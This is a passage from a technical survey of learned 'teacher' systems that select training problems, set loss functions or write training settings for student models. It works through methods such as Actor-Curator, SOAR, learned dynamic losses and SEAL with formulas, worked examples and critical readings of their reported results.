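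Training and scoring the proxies took 1,996 GPU hours, slightly more than the 1,892 for the student's own run. Because the teacher uses less general text, it saved an average of 106 GPU hours per mathematics run compared with RegMix. At that rate, it would take about 19 runs to save as many GPU hours as the proxies used, not counting the hours spent on RegMix's own proxies. A developer with only a few models to train would therefore choose this teacher for its higher scores.

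### Choosing among existing problems

After pre-training, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The student model, like the teacher, learns from rewards, and the teacher chooses which problems the student attempts.

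The teacher in *Actor-Curator* is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It takes the text of a problem as input and outputs a positive weight. Problems with larger weights are more likely to enter the next batch. Because the teacher works from the text, it can give a sensible weight to a problem the student has never tried. Its input contains no information about the student, so it can adapt to the student's progress only through updates to its own parameters after each batch.

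Those updates need a reward for each problem. Let p(x) be the importance of problem x in the final evaluation, and let s(x) and s′(x) be the student's average scores on it before and after an update. The total improvement is

u = Σ p(x) · (s′(x) − s(x))

Measuring s′(x) directly would require a new set of attempts from the updated student. *Actor-Curator* avoids this by reusing the old attempts. Define the advantage of an answer y as its score minus the old average, A(y) = R(y) − s(x). Averaged over answers from the updated student, the advantage is exactly s′(x) − s(x). The same average can come from the old student's answers if each one counts in proportion to how much more probable the update made it. Writing π(y) and π′(y) for the probability of answer y before and after the update, the utility of problem x is

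u(x) = p(x) · average over old answers of [π′(y)/π(y)] · A(y)

and the utilities of all the problems add up to u. The updated student only has to compute the probabilities of answers that already exist, which is much cheaper than writing new ones.

For example, suppose the student solved a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, so s(x) = 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If the update makes each right answer 1.3 times as probable and each wrong answer 0.9 times as probable, the average is

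(2 × 1.3 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.9 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.075

which matches a rise in the success rate from 0.25 to 0.325.

This utility measures how much the student improved on x, whatever caused the improvement. A teacher needs a measure of how much training on x helped with everything else. The two are the same if every problem has its own parameters, as in a lookup table. For a neural network, *Actor-Curator* treats the utility as an approximation that holds when updates are small. Ding and Ye's formula suggests that the approximation is reasonable when the batch resembles the whole collection. For plain gradient steps, the formula makes the effect of one batch on another the same in both directions, so a problem gains about as much from the rest of its batch as the rest gains from it. If the batch is representative, a problem that improves a lot therefore also helps the whole collection a lot. But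 the teacher is meant to pick unusual batches, so the match can only be rough.

The teacher observes utilities only for the problems it picked. To correct for this, *Actor-Curator* divides each observed utility by the probability of picking that problem and sets the estimates for all the others to zero. Averaged over many draws, the estimate Û(x) then equals the true utility. The new probabilities are those that minimize

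KL(new ‖ old) − η Σ new(x) · Û(x)

where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and η sets the size of the step. This method, online stochastic mirror descent, has a simple solution: multiply each old probability by e^(ηÛ(x)) and rescale so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a teacher chooses among three equally important problems, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It draws C, and the student's success rate on C rises by 0.075. The utility is 0.075/3 = 0.025, and dividing by C's probability, 0.2, gives an estimate of 0.125. With η = 4, the update is as follows.

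| Problem | Old probability | Estimate Û | Factor e^(4Û) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.125 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A and B become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1. If the student had become worse at C by the same amount, C's probability would have dropped to 0.13. If the teacher had drawn A and seen the same gain of 0.075, A's probability would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.55, because the teacher draws A more often and each draw therefore carries less weight.

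With a neural network in place of the table, the designers make the same trade-off by gradient descent and limit how far each update can move the weights. To avoid scoring the full collection at every step, a fixed random process first draws 2,048 candidates. The teacher then weighs these and draws 256, and the student attempts each one eight times. The designers now divide the estimates by the probability of passing both stages. Results were similar with 512 candidates, but training became unstable with 8,192. The teacher's weights have no influence during the first 20 steps, when the student is still changing too erratically for its results to be useful feedback.

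The researchers compared this teacher with uniform random sampling and two other 2025 methods, SEC (Self-Evolving Curriculum) and PCL (Prompt Curriculum Learning). The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. In the Countdown task, the student uses arithmetic to reach a target number, and in ARC-1D it infers a rule from examples. Zebra consists of logic puzzles, and MATH500 and AIME24 contain competition mathematics.

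| Benchmark | Uniform | SEC | PCL | *Actor-Curator* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.74 | 58.87 | 57.24 | 62.12 |
| Zebra | 35.12 | 36.00 | 34.12 | 37.62 |
| ARC-1D | 26.74 | 27.87 | 26.37 | 36.37 |
| MATH500 | 83.00 | 81.00 | 79.79 | 81.00 |
| AIME24 | 23.33 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 30.00 |

Each number is the best of the scores measured every ten steps over the first 100 steps, which inflates the results of every method, especially those whose scores fluctuate most. The gain on ARC-1D is large. On AIME24, the gain from 23.33 to 30 per cent means nine correct answers instead of seven, because the test has only 30 problems. On MATH500, uniform sampling did better than the teacher. With a second student, Llama3.2-3B, the teacher came first on every benchmark except Zebra, but usually by a smaller margin, such as 35.25 against 34.50 for PCL on ARC-1D.

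The teacher adds 9 to 19 per cent to training time, depending on the student and the task. The paper reports savings in training steps, compared with uniform sampling, of 81 per cent on Zebra, 58 per cent on Countdown and 24 per cent on ARC-1D. If the ARC-1D figure means 24 per cent fewer steps, and each step takes 17 per cent longer, training time falls by about 11 per cent.

### Rewarding difficulty instead of progress

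SEC and PCL use a problem's difficulty as a proxy for how much the student would learn from it. SEC is a bandit that chooses among human-defined groups of problems, using the same moving average Q as a simple bandit teacher. Its reward is the average absolute advantage in the group. PCL trains a network to predict the student's success rate on each problem and picks the problems with predicted rates closest to 50 per cent.

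The two rules favor the same problems. Common training algorithms divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores on that problem. If the student solves a problem with probability p, and answers are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A right answer, with probability p, then has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and a wrong answer, with probability 1 − p, has −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average size is

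2p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the student always fails or always succeeds.

The proxy's zeros at both ends are justified, because if all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. Between the ends, the proxy is weaker. A question about the result of a coin toss has a success rate of one half but teaches nothing. Two problems with the same success rate also get the same reward, even if only one develops a skill that the evaluation requires. In the table above, SEC beat uniform sampling by 14 points on Countdown, but on the other benchmarks it was at most about a point better and sometimes worse. With the Llama student, it had no advantage on Countdown either (62.78 against 63.12). *Actor-Curator* tested SEC's reward in place of its own, with the rest of the system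 unchanged, and the system performed worse.

A difficulty proxy can also train a teacher that writes problems. *TTSR* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher to adapt it to test questions without known answers. As the student, the model attempts each question 16 times and treats the most common answer as correct. As the teacher, it receives failed attempts, describes the weaknesses they reveal, and writes two easier variants of each question. Its reward for a variant is 4s(1 − s), minus a penalty for near-copies, where s is the share of the student's attempts that agree with the most common answer. Before the penalty, this reward also peaks at s = 0.5 but falls more steeply, to 0.36 at s = 0.1 or 0.9.

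The teacher learned to write problems of the rewarded difficulty. On MATH500, 16 per cent of the original questions had s between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 67 per cent of the variants. With Qwen3-8B as the model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 4.1 points higher than with a method that trains only on the test questions themselves. The system built by He and colleagues also keeps a record of persistent weaknesses and gives the student written advice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Another limitation is that s measures whether attempts agree, not whether they are correct. If 15 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, s is 0.94, and the problem counts as nearly mastered under the formula.

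### Writing new problems for a measured gain

Selecting problems cannot help when every available problem is too hard. If the student never succeeds, no attempt is better than any other, so there is nothing to reinforce. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt thousands of competition problems 128 times each and kept only those it never solved. This left 719 problems from the MATH benchmark and 1,428 from the HARP benchmark. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

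The SOAR system starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes question-and-answer pairs, and the student trains on them by reinforcement learning. The teacher's prompt lists only general topics and a format, so the hard problems affect the teacher only through its reward.

At each step the teacher writes 256 pairs, which the system divides into four sets of 64. For each set, four copies of the student train for ten updates and then attempt 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is the average change in the copies' accuracy, and all 64 pairs receive it. To update the teacher, the algorithm subtracts from each set's reward the average of the other three. If the four sets raised accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, the results are 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. The teacher becomes more likely to write questions like those in the first set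 and less likely to write questions like those in the last two. As with the 2018 teacher, good and bad choices receive the same reward, but here each reward covers 64 choices instead of many thousands.

After each step the student returns to its starting point, unless the average reward over the last three steps exceeds one percentage point. In that case the system saves the set of questions with the highest reward, and of the four students trained on that set, one with the median reward becomes the new starting point. One percentage point is less than one extra problem out of 64, but the reward is averaged over 48 short student runs. The starting point was replaced at most four times.

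Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh students on the hard training problems together with the teacher's questions. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Student's training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Plus 128 questions from a teacher trained on a difficulty proxy | 14.1 | 9.6 |
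| Plus 128 questions from a SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus the saved questions (128 to 256) | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Plus 6,750 real MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The first row is above zero because the student can sometimes solve a problem that it has failed 128 times, as Sundaram and colleagues explain on their project page. A problem that the student solves once in 400 attempts on average has a 73 per cent chance of passing the filter and an 8 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 32 new attempts.

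The gains are large relative to the baseline but small in absolute terms. With one attempt per problem, students that used the saved questions solved 1.7 per cent of the MATH test set (about six of 360 problems), compared with 0.5 per cent (about two) for students trained only on the hard problems. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third benchmark that was not used to train the teachers. The success rate over 32 attempts rose from 6.9 per cent to 10.6 per cent with questions from MATH runs and to 12.0 per cent with questions from HARP runs. The teacher itself did not become better at solving the hard problems.

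The model had some of this ability before training. Its questions sometimes helped a student as much as the trained teacher's did, and training mainly made it produce useful questions more reliably.

To test the difficulty proxy, Sundaram and colleagues changed only the reward. By the formula in the paper, each question earns 1 minus the student's success rate, or 0 if the student never solves it, so the proxy favors questions the student can barely solve. A question solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, while one solved half the time earns only 0.5, although their project page describes the proxy as rewarding a success rate of about 50 per cent.

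The proxy reward rose smoothly during training while the questions became increasingly alike. In a sample of 128 questions, the effective number of distinct questions was 34.9 for the untrained model, 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR teachers trained on MATH and HARP, and 10.8 for the proxy teachers. Some of the three proxy teachers produced very effective questions, but questions from one made student performance collapse on all three benchmarks. With so few teachers, that one failure has a large effect on the average. The standard deviation on MATH was 7.5 points for the proxy and 3.7 for SOAR, so it is clearer that the proxy is unstable than exactly how much the scores differ.

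Sundaram and colleagues found a more surprising result about the answers the teacher supplied. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check samples of the questions.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proxy teachers | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR teachers | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Two-thirds of the saved questions came with a wrong answer or had no possible right answer. For example, one gives 3 as the answer for x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y², which has no single solution. Yet the saved questions helped the student more than the proxy teachers' questions, over half of which had correct answers. The student earns part of its reward for presenting a final answer in the required form, which it can do even on a faulty question. But the hard problems also offer this reward, so it alone does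 not explain the gain.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck. Their data fit this conclusion, but the question sets they compare differ in variety as well as correctness. A cleaner test would be to correct the answers in one set and train new students on both versions.

A SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU hours, to produce at most 256 saved questions for a small student. Training one fresh student took about 96 GPU hours. Sundaram and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone would help by giving the student four times as many attempts at each hard training problem. This raised the MATH score only from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent, though it still used far less computation than SOAR. Where real easier problems exist, they are the better choice on MATH.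 Training with 128 of them, picked at random from the MATH training set, brought students to 21.8 per cent without any teacher.

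## Teachers that choose the loss function, the model class or the training settings

The teachers described so far choose the data, while a person writes the loss function. A teacher can instead leave the data alone and set the loss function. The same picture may then move the student's parameters in different directions early and late in training. The training loss also stops being a sign of progress, because it can fall when the teacher changes the formula, even if the student has learned nothing. The teacher therefore needs a fixed measure to optimize, usually performance on a held-out set.

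### A loss function with adjustable coefficients

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) built a teacher of this kind in *Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions*. Their students classified images or translated German into English. For an image of class y, write pⱼ for the probability that the student gives to class j. The ordinary loss, −log p_y, looks only at the right class. Wu and colleagues replaced it with

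S = Σⱼ Φ(y, j) · log pⱼ, loss = −σ(S)

where σ is the sigmoid and Φ is a table with one row and one column per class. If Φ(y, j) is positive for some wrong class j, the student can lower its loss by raising pⱼ as well. If it is negative, the student gains by pushing pⱼ down harder than usual.

With ten classes, the teacher receives 13 numbers: the iteration, the student's training accuracy, its held-out accuracy and its held-out precision on each class. None of them describes an individual example. The teacher stores ten versions of the table Φ, which take 1,000 parameters, and outputs a weighted average of them. It uses another 130 parameters to compute the weights from the 13 inputs. For translation, the classes are about 25,000 word pieces and a full table would have 625 million entries, so Wu and colleagues kept only the diagonal, which has one coefficient per word piece.

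They also plotted part of Φ for a student learning CIFAR-100. At epoch 20, the coefficients linked similar classes, such as otter and dolphin or baby and boy. By epoch 60, those coefficients had become more negative, so the loss pushed these classes apart. The pattern is easy to understand, but the plot covers only two of the 100 rows.

### When a new loss is only a new set of weights

Self-paced learning already showed that choosing data can amount to changing the loss, since dropping examples above a threshold has the same effect as capping their loss. The reverse also holds for many losses. Suppose a loss l depends only on the probability p of the right class. By the chain rule, its gradient is

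w · (gradient of −log p), with w = −p · l′(p)

A step with the new loss is therefore identical to a step with the ordinary loss in which each example has weight w, recomputed from the student's current prediction. (An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each step, largely cancels any constant weight that all examples share.)

The simplest Φ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then −p/(1 + p), and the weight is p/(1 + p)². An easy example with p = 0.82 has weight 0.25, and a hard one with p = 0.08 has weight 0.07. The easy example therefore counts 3.6 times as much, even if the teacher never changes Φ. In the translation experiments Φ is always diagonal, so a teacher that weighted each word of the training text could have produced exactly the same steps.

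Off-diagonal entries are different. Suppose the student sees an otter and assigns probability 0.6 to otter, 0.3 to dolphin and 0.1 to clock. The table shows how fast gradient descent moves the score behind each probability, leaving out σ, which only multiplies a whole row by a positive number.

| Loss | Otter | Dolphin | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary, with weight 2 | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
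| Φ row: 1, −0.5, 0 | +0.70 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| Φ row: 1, +0.5, 0 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

Changing the example's weight scales the whole first row, so the score for dolphin always falls three times as fast as the score for clock. In the third row the ratio is 13 to 1, and in the fourth the score for dolphin rises although dolphin is the wrong answer. No positive weight on this example can produce either result. A data teacher could still reproduce the fourth row by adding a copy of the picture with the label "dolphin" and half the weight. To reproduce the third row, it would have to give the copy a negative weight. How much the two kinds of teacher differ therefore depends on which labels and weights the data teacher may use.

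### Gradients in place of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could train this teacher, with Φ as the action. Wu and colleagues decided against it because it would probably need a huge number of student runs. They used gradients instead, as the 2020 reweighting teacher later did. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with the average probability that the student assigns to the right answer. They traced the effect of Φ backward through the whole run, not just the last two steps.

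Let gₜ be the rate at which final held-out performance changes with the student's parameters at step t. After training the student to the end, the algorithm computes g for the last step and works back:

gₜ = gₜ₊₁ − η Hₜ gₜ₊₁

credit for Φ at step t = −η Cₜ gₜ₊₁

Here η is the learning rate, Hₜ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the student's parameters, and Cₜ measures how the loss gradient would change if each coefficient of Φ changed slightly. The second line combines how a change in Φ would have altered this step with whether that alteration would have helped in the end. Each coefficient thus gets its own credit at each step, but training the teacher still takes 60 complete student runs on MNIST, 100 on the CIFAR datasets and 50 for translation.

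The next table compares the results with the ordinary loss and with the best of the other losses that Wu and colleagues tried. The image results are error rates, so lower is better. The translation results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, so higher is better.

| Student | Ordinary loss | Best other loss | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 12.45 | 11.34 | 10.82 |
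| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 7.51 | 7.01 | 6.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.08 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.38 | 29.56 | 29.25 |
| One-layer LSTM, translation | 27.28 | 28.12 | 29.52 |
| Transformer, translation | 34.01 | 34.46 | 34.80 |

The teacher gave the best result with every student, but its lead over the next-best loss was sometimes tiny. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the difference was six test images out of 10,000. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. It also doesn't compare the teacher with a fixed Φ, so the gain might come from changing the loss during training, from a good Φ that could have stayed constant, or from the sigmoid, which already reweights examples.

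### A loss network and a teacher with memory

The 2018 loss teacher receives the student's current accuracy but not its own earlier settings. Hai, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *L2T-DLN* by making the teacher an LSTM, whose memory carries over from one adjustment of the loss to the next. They also replaced the table Φ with a small neural network that takes the student's output and the label and returns the loss. After every 25 student steps, the system computes how a small change in each parameter of this loss network would have changed the student's held-out error. The LSTM receives these gradients one parameter at a time and outputs the change to make. The student then trains for another 25 steps with the new loss, and the system backpropagates the student's held-out error to update the LSTM.

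This teacher, an LSTM, does the job of an optimizer, so Hai and colleagues could replace it with standard optimizers. With ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, the student reached 90.65 per cent accuracy with the LSTM, 90.17 with Adam and 89.05 with plain gradient descent, compared with 87.6 with the ordinary loss. Like the LSTM, Adam keeps information from earlier steps, in the form of running averages of past gradients, so some form of memory seems to help. But Adam is a hand-written rule, and it achieved about five-sixths of the LSTM's gain over the ordinary loss, so learning the teacher added about half a point.

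The size of that overall gain is uncertain because Hai and colleagues probably took their CIFAR-10 accuracies for the ordinary loss and the 2018 teacher from the 2018 paper, which used batches of 128 images, while they used batches of 25. For all four students, these accuracies match the 2018 error rates after rounding.

A separate ablation varies the number of student steps over which the system traces the effect of the loss. If the system adjusts the loss after every step and traces the effect back over that step alone, accuracy falls to 81.40 per cent, well below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. Accuracy is 89.95 per cent with 10 steps, 90.70 with 25 and 90.74 with 75, but with 75 steps each round of teacher training takes 76.7 seconds instead of 13.4.

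Reinforcement learning remains competitive with gradients for training loss teachers. ALA, an earlier loss teacher that Huang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, brought its student to 74.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs. Students reached 74.2 per cent with the gradient-trained LSTM teacher and 73.5 per cent with the ordinary loss. Hai and colleagues attribute ALA's lead to its longer stages of 200 student steps, which would require too much computation in their own method.

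### The model class

In Fan and colleagues' framework, the third thing a teacher could set is the hypothesis space. They give the example of choosing between linear and polynomial functions but did not test it.

The closest worked example is architecture search. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2017) trains a controller network to design another network layer by layer, choosing such things as the number and size of filters. The controller's reward is the held-out accuracy of the designed network after training. Choosing a loss can work about as well as this kind of search. Wu and colleagues report an error of 3.42 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a hand-designed network trained with their loss teacher, compared with 3.41 per cent for NASNet, a design found by a later search.

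The controller has a policy, actions and a reward, but it does not teach during training. It makes all its design choices before the student's first training step and receives no information about that student's progress during the run. Each student affects only the designs of later students.

A teacher that controls the model class in the full sense would change the hypothesis space during training. The student would have to keep what it had learned, which is possible when the new space contains the old one. For example, a student that has fitted w₁x + w₀ can move to w₂x² + w₁x + w₀ with w₂ = 0 and still compute the same function. A teacher that chooses the loss could do nearly the same by starting with a very large penalty on w₂² and reducing it later. The distinction between the loss and the hypothesis space is therefore no sharper than the one between the loss and the data.

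### A learned objective reduced to a formula

Nobody has replaced the loss teachers above with a short rule that works as well, but *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) replaced a learned training objective with such a rule. The students in that work were reinforcement-learning agents, mostly controlling simulated robots.

After an agent has tried an action, let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected, and let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The agent's training maximizes the average of

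r·A − f(r, A)

The first term favors good actions. The second, the drift function f, penalizes large changes. In PPO, a widely used algorithm, f cancels the incentive to make a good action more likely once r exceeds 1 + ε, or a bad action less likely once r falls below 1 − ε, where ε is small.

Lu and colleagues replaced f with a network that has one hidden layer of 128 units and starts out close to PPO. They built it so that f is never negative and has zero value and zero slope at r = 1. In an idealized setting, an agent trained with any drift function that has these properties provably never gets worse from one update to the next and eventually reaches the best policy. They trained the network by evolution strategies, which add random changes to its parameters, train an agent to the end with each version, and move the parameters toward the changes that gave the best final agents. They used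 32 versions in each of 672 rounds, so they trained about 21,500 agents, all learning to move a four-legged robot called Ant.

The network depends only on r and A, so the researchers could plot its effect for every combination. They found two main features and wrote them as a formula:

f = ReLU(x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)A, if A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A log r, if A < 0

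where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a good action with A = 1, the incentive to raise its probability further is 1 at r = 1, 0.94 at r = 1.5 and 0.42 at r = 3. It fades gradually, where PPO cuts it off. For a bad action with A = −1, the incentive to lower its probability shrinks and then reverses at about r = 0.56. Below that point the objective pushes the probability back up, so the agent keeps trying actions that look poor at the moment.

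Agents trained with the formula did as well as those trained with the network, which is good evidence that the formula captures the parts that matter. Both groups beat PPO on most of the robot tasks, although the network had learned from Ant alone. The network also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula did not improve performance, so Lu and colleagues regard them as side effects of the network's design.

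Several choices made this reduction possible. Lu and colleagues limited the inputs, partly because more would have made the function harder to analyze, and the function stays the same throughout training. By contrast, the loss table of the 2018 teacher changes with 13 measurements of the student. Starting near PPO probably helped too, since a version that learned from scratch did much worse. However, Lu and colleagues warn that the network may have adapted to details of the PPO code in which they trained it.

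Later systems learn much more of the training procedure. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned rule that determines both what the agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. A person normally chooses both, for example by having the agent predict its future reward. The rule was trained only on toy problems, but agents could use it to learn Atari games. The abstract reports only "non-trivial performance" on those games.

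Its successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Agents that use it match or surpass agents with human-designed objectives on Atari and two other sets of games, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which tests a released version of the rule. One version of the search for the rule used 57 Atari games, whereas Lu and colleagues trained their network only on Ant. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a smaller scale, that search used about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total.

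Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report on their project page, *disco rl*, that the new predictions pick out upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's behavior will be. This describes some of the information the rule uses, but it doesn't provide a formula to run in place of the network, so it can't be put through a test like the one Lu and colleagues passed.

### Models that write their own training settings

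A language model can write training choices as text, so one model can set the data, part of the loss and the training settings together. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which determines how a copy of the model is fine-tuned. The copy is then tested, and the self-edit is rewarded or not depending on the score. The same model is both teacher and student, though they note that a separate teacher could write the edits.

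The experiment most relevant to this section used a puzzle from ARC, a benchmark that gives a few pairs of colored grids and asks for the missing output of another. The self-edit switched four kinds of data augmentation on or off, such as rotated or resized copies of the grids. It also set the learning rate, the number of epochs, and whether the loss was computed on every token or only on those in the answers. This last setting is again a weighting, with each token weighted 0 or 1.

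Zweiger and colleagues sampled 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles and fine-tuned the model to imitate the ones that led to a correct answer. On eight new puzzles with five self-edits each, 29 of the 40 edits worked, compared with 8 of 40 before this training. But they had selected only puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, and a single configuration designed by people solved all eight. The model therefore needed to find only one good configuration, so the experiment does not show that it can adapt its settings to each puzzle.

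In the other experiment, the self-edit was a list of implications of a short encyclopedia passage. The copy trained on this list, then answered questions without access to the passage. One round of teacher training took 750 fine-tuning runs (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit) and about six hours on two GPUs. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone, 39.7 with implications from the model before SEAL training, 46.3 with implications from the much larger GPT-4.1, and 47.0 with implications from the model after two rounds of SEAL.

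The wording of the request mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning.

| Request to the model | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Make a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Make a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

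An untrained model asked to rewrite the passage did better than a trained model asked for implications. Training also made the self-edits longer in the example that Zweiger and colleagues show, and asking for a long list gave that benefit directly. They report that training added roughly 6 to 11 points whatever the request, but the gain for the long list was 2.5. Training still improved results for every request, and the best result came from combining training with a good request.

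SEAL's reward covers only the current material. When the researchers applied a series of self-edits to the same model, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the request too, along with settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. In one version, the model also received an archive of the two best and two worst requests so far, initially filled with human-written ones. The table gives accuracy on 200 passages not used for training.

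| Rounds of training | Fixed: implications | Fixed: rewrite | Model's own request | Own request with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The 4.4 per cent came from a learning rate high enough to ruin the copy. The archive recorded similar failures during training, and the model soon chose lower rates. This version's best request was for paraphrases followed by implications, which is close to a mixture of the two best human requests in the archive, and it never displaced either of them. The model also stopped exploring. By the fourth round, its five proposed requests had nearly identical wording and the same settings.

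The best result in the table came from the fixed request to rewrite, before any training. Further rounds made the result worse, whereas in SEAL they had improved it. Cheong and colleagues used a different model and left the original passage out of the fine-tuning data, among other changes, and did not isolate which change caused the difference.

In all these systems, gradient descent computes the change to the student's weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) removes that step. The model compares its internal activity on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, then writes a short program that deletes the direction of the difference from one of its layers. People can read the program line by line, but they cannot tell from the code what the deleted direction represented in the model.

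## Describing what a trained teacher does

Listing all 325 parameters of the 2018 keep-or-drop teacher would explain little, because every input acts through 12 hidden units. Fan and colleagues also rescale the 25 inputs for each example so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the size of each input depend on all the others. For instance, as the count of mini-batches grows during training, the same loss rank becomes a smaller input, other things being equal. Researchers have therefore mostly described trained teachers by recording their choices or changing their inputs. A few have instead built teachers or schedules that people can read directly.

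### Sorting the choices by difficulty

Fan and colleagues logged which examples their frozen teacher dropped while teaching a fresh student. They ranked the examples in each mini-batch by loss, divided the ranking into five equal bands from hardest to easiest, and plotted how many the teacher dropped from each band in every epoch. In an MNIST mini-batch of 20, the hardest band holds the four images with the highest losses.

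On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the teacher dropped more and more images, mostly easy ones, as training went on, which is the reverse of what self-paced learning does. On IMDB, however, the teacher moved from easy reviews to hard ones, much as a designed curriculum would.

Fan and colleagues offer what they call an intuitive explanation, which is that hard reviews may disrupt the LSTM's early training because such networks are difficult to initialize. Hard reviews are also more likely to contain noise. The image networks are easier to initialize and their data are cleaner, so those students can use hard examples from the start. The researchers did not test this explanation. One test would be to give some MNIST images wrong labels and train a new teacher. If noise is the reason, the new teacher should drop more of the high-loss images. Another test would be to start the LSTM from pre-trained weights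 and see whether the easy-first pattern on IMDB weakens. The image and text tasks differ in the type of network, the number of classes and the amount of data, and any of these might explain why the teaching differs.

A reader also cannot tell from the log which input the teacher responds to. With two classes, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the right class. The margin rises exactly as the loss falls, so sorting the log by margin would only reverse its order. With ten classes, images with the same loss can have different margins. If the student gives the right class a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The margin is 0.33 if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and −0.2 if it all goes to one of them. A teacher that responded only to the margin would treat these two images differently, but they would fall in the same band of the log.

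"Hard" is also relative to the mini-batch. A student with 96 per cent accuracy misclassifies fewer than one image in 20 on average, so it already classifies most of the four images in the hardest band correctly.

### Removing inputs

Fan and colleagues tested which inputs the teacher needs by removing one group at a time and training a new teacher on the rest. They did this only on MNIST, the fastest of their tasks. Removing either the three measurements of the student's progress or the 12 inputs that combine information about the student and the image eliminated the teacher's advantage over ordinary training. Removing the ten label inputs reduced the advantage only slightly.

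The three progress measurements are the same for every image in a mini-batch, so they cannot by themselves favor one image over another, but they can change the rule as training goes on. The teacher fails without them, which suggests that timing matters. This fits the log, where the teacher drops more easy images in later epochs. A teacher without the combined inputs receives information about the stage of training and the digit in the image, but has no measure of whether the image is hard.

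However, this method compares different teachers, so it shows what information a teacher of this design needs to help, but not what the original teacher does with that information. A new teacher might also fail because its own training went badly. Removing whole groups of inputs reveals little about single inputs, since a teacher might manage without either the loss rank or the margin rank as long as it has the other. The result for labels may also not hold elsewhere, because on CIFAR-10 the later reweighting teacher achieved most of its gain with the label as its only input.

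### Plotting the schedule over time

The schedule of a teacher that sets a data mixture is easy to plot, with one line for each share. Yang and colleagues plotted the schedules that their Data Mixing Agent produced for a student learning mathematics. When the agent controlled only the shares of general and mathematical text, it favored general text at first, then quickly raised the share of mathematical text, and finally brought back some general text until the mixture settled near the fixed one chosen by RegMix. The version that only imitated highly ranked schedules raised the share of mathematical text almost steadily, from 45 per cent to over 60 per cent.

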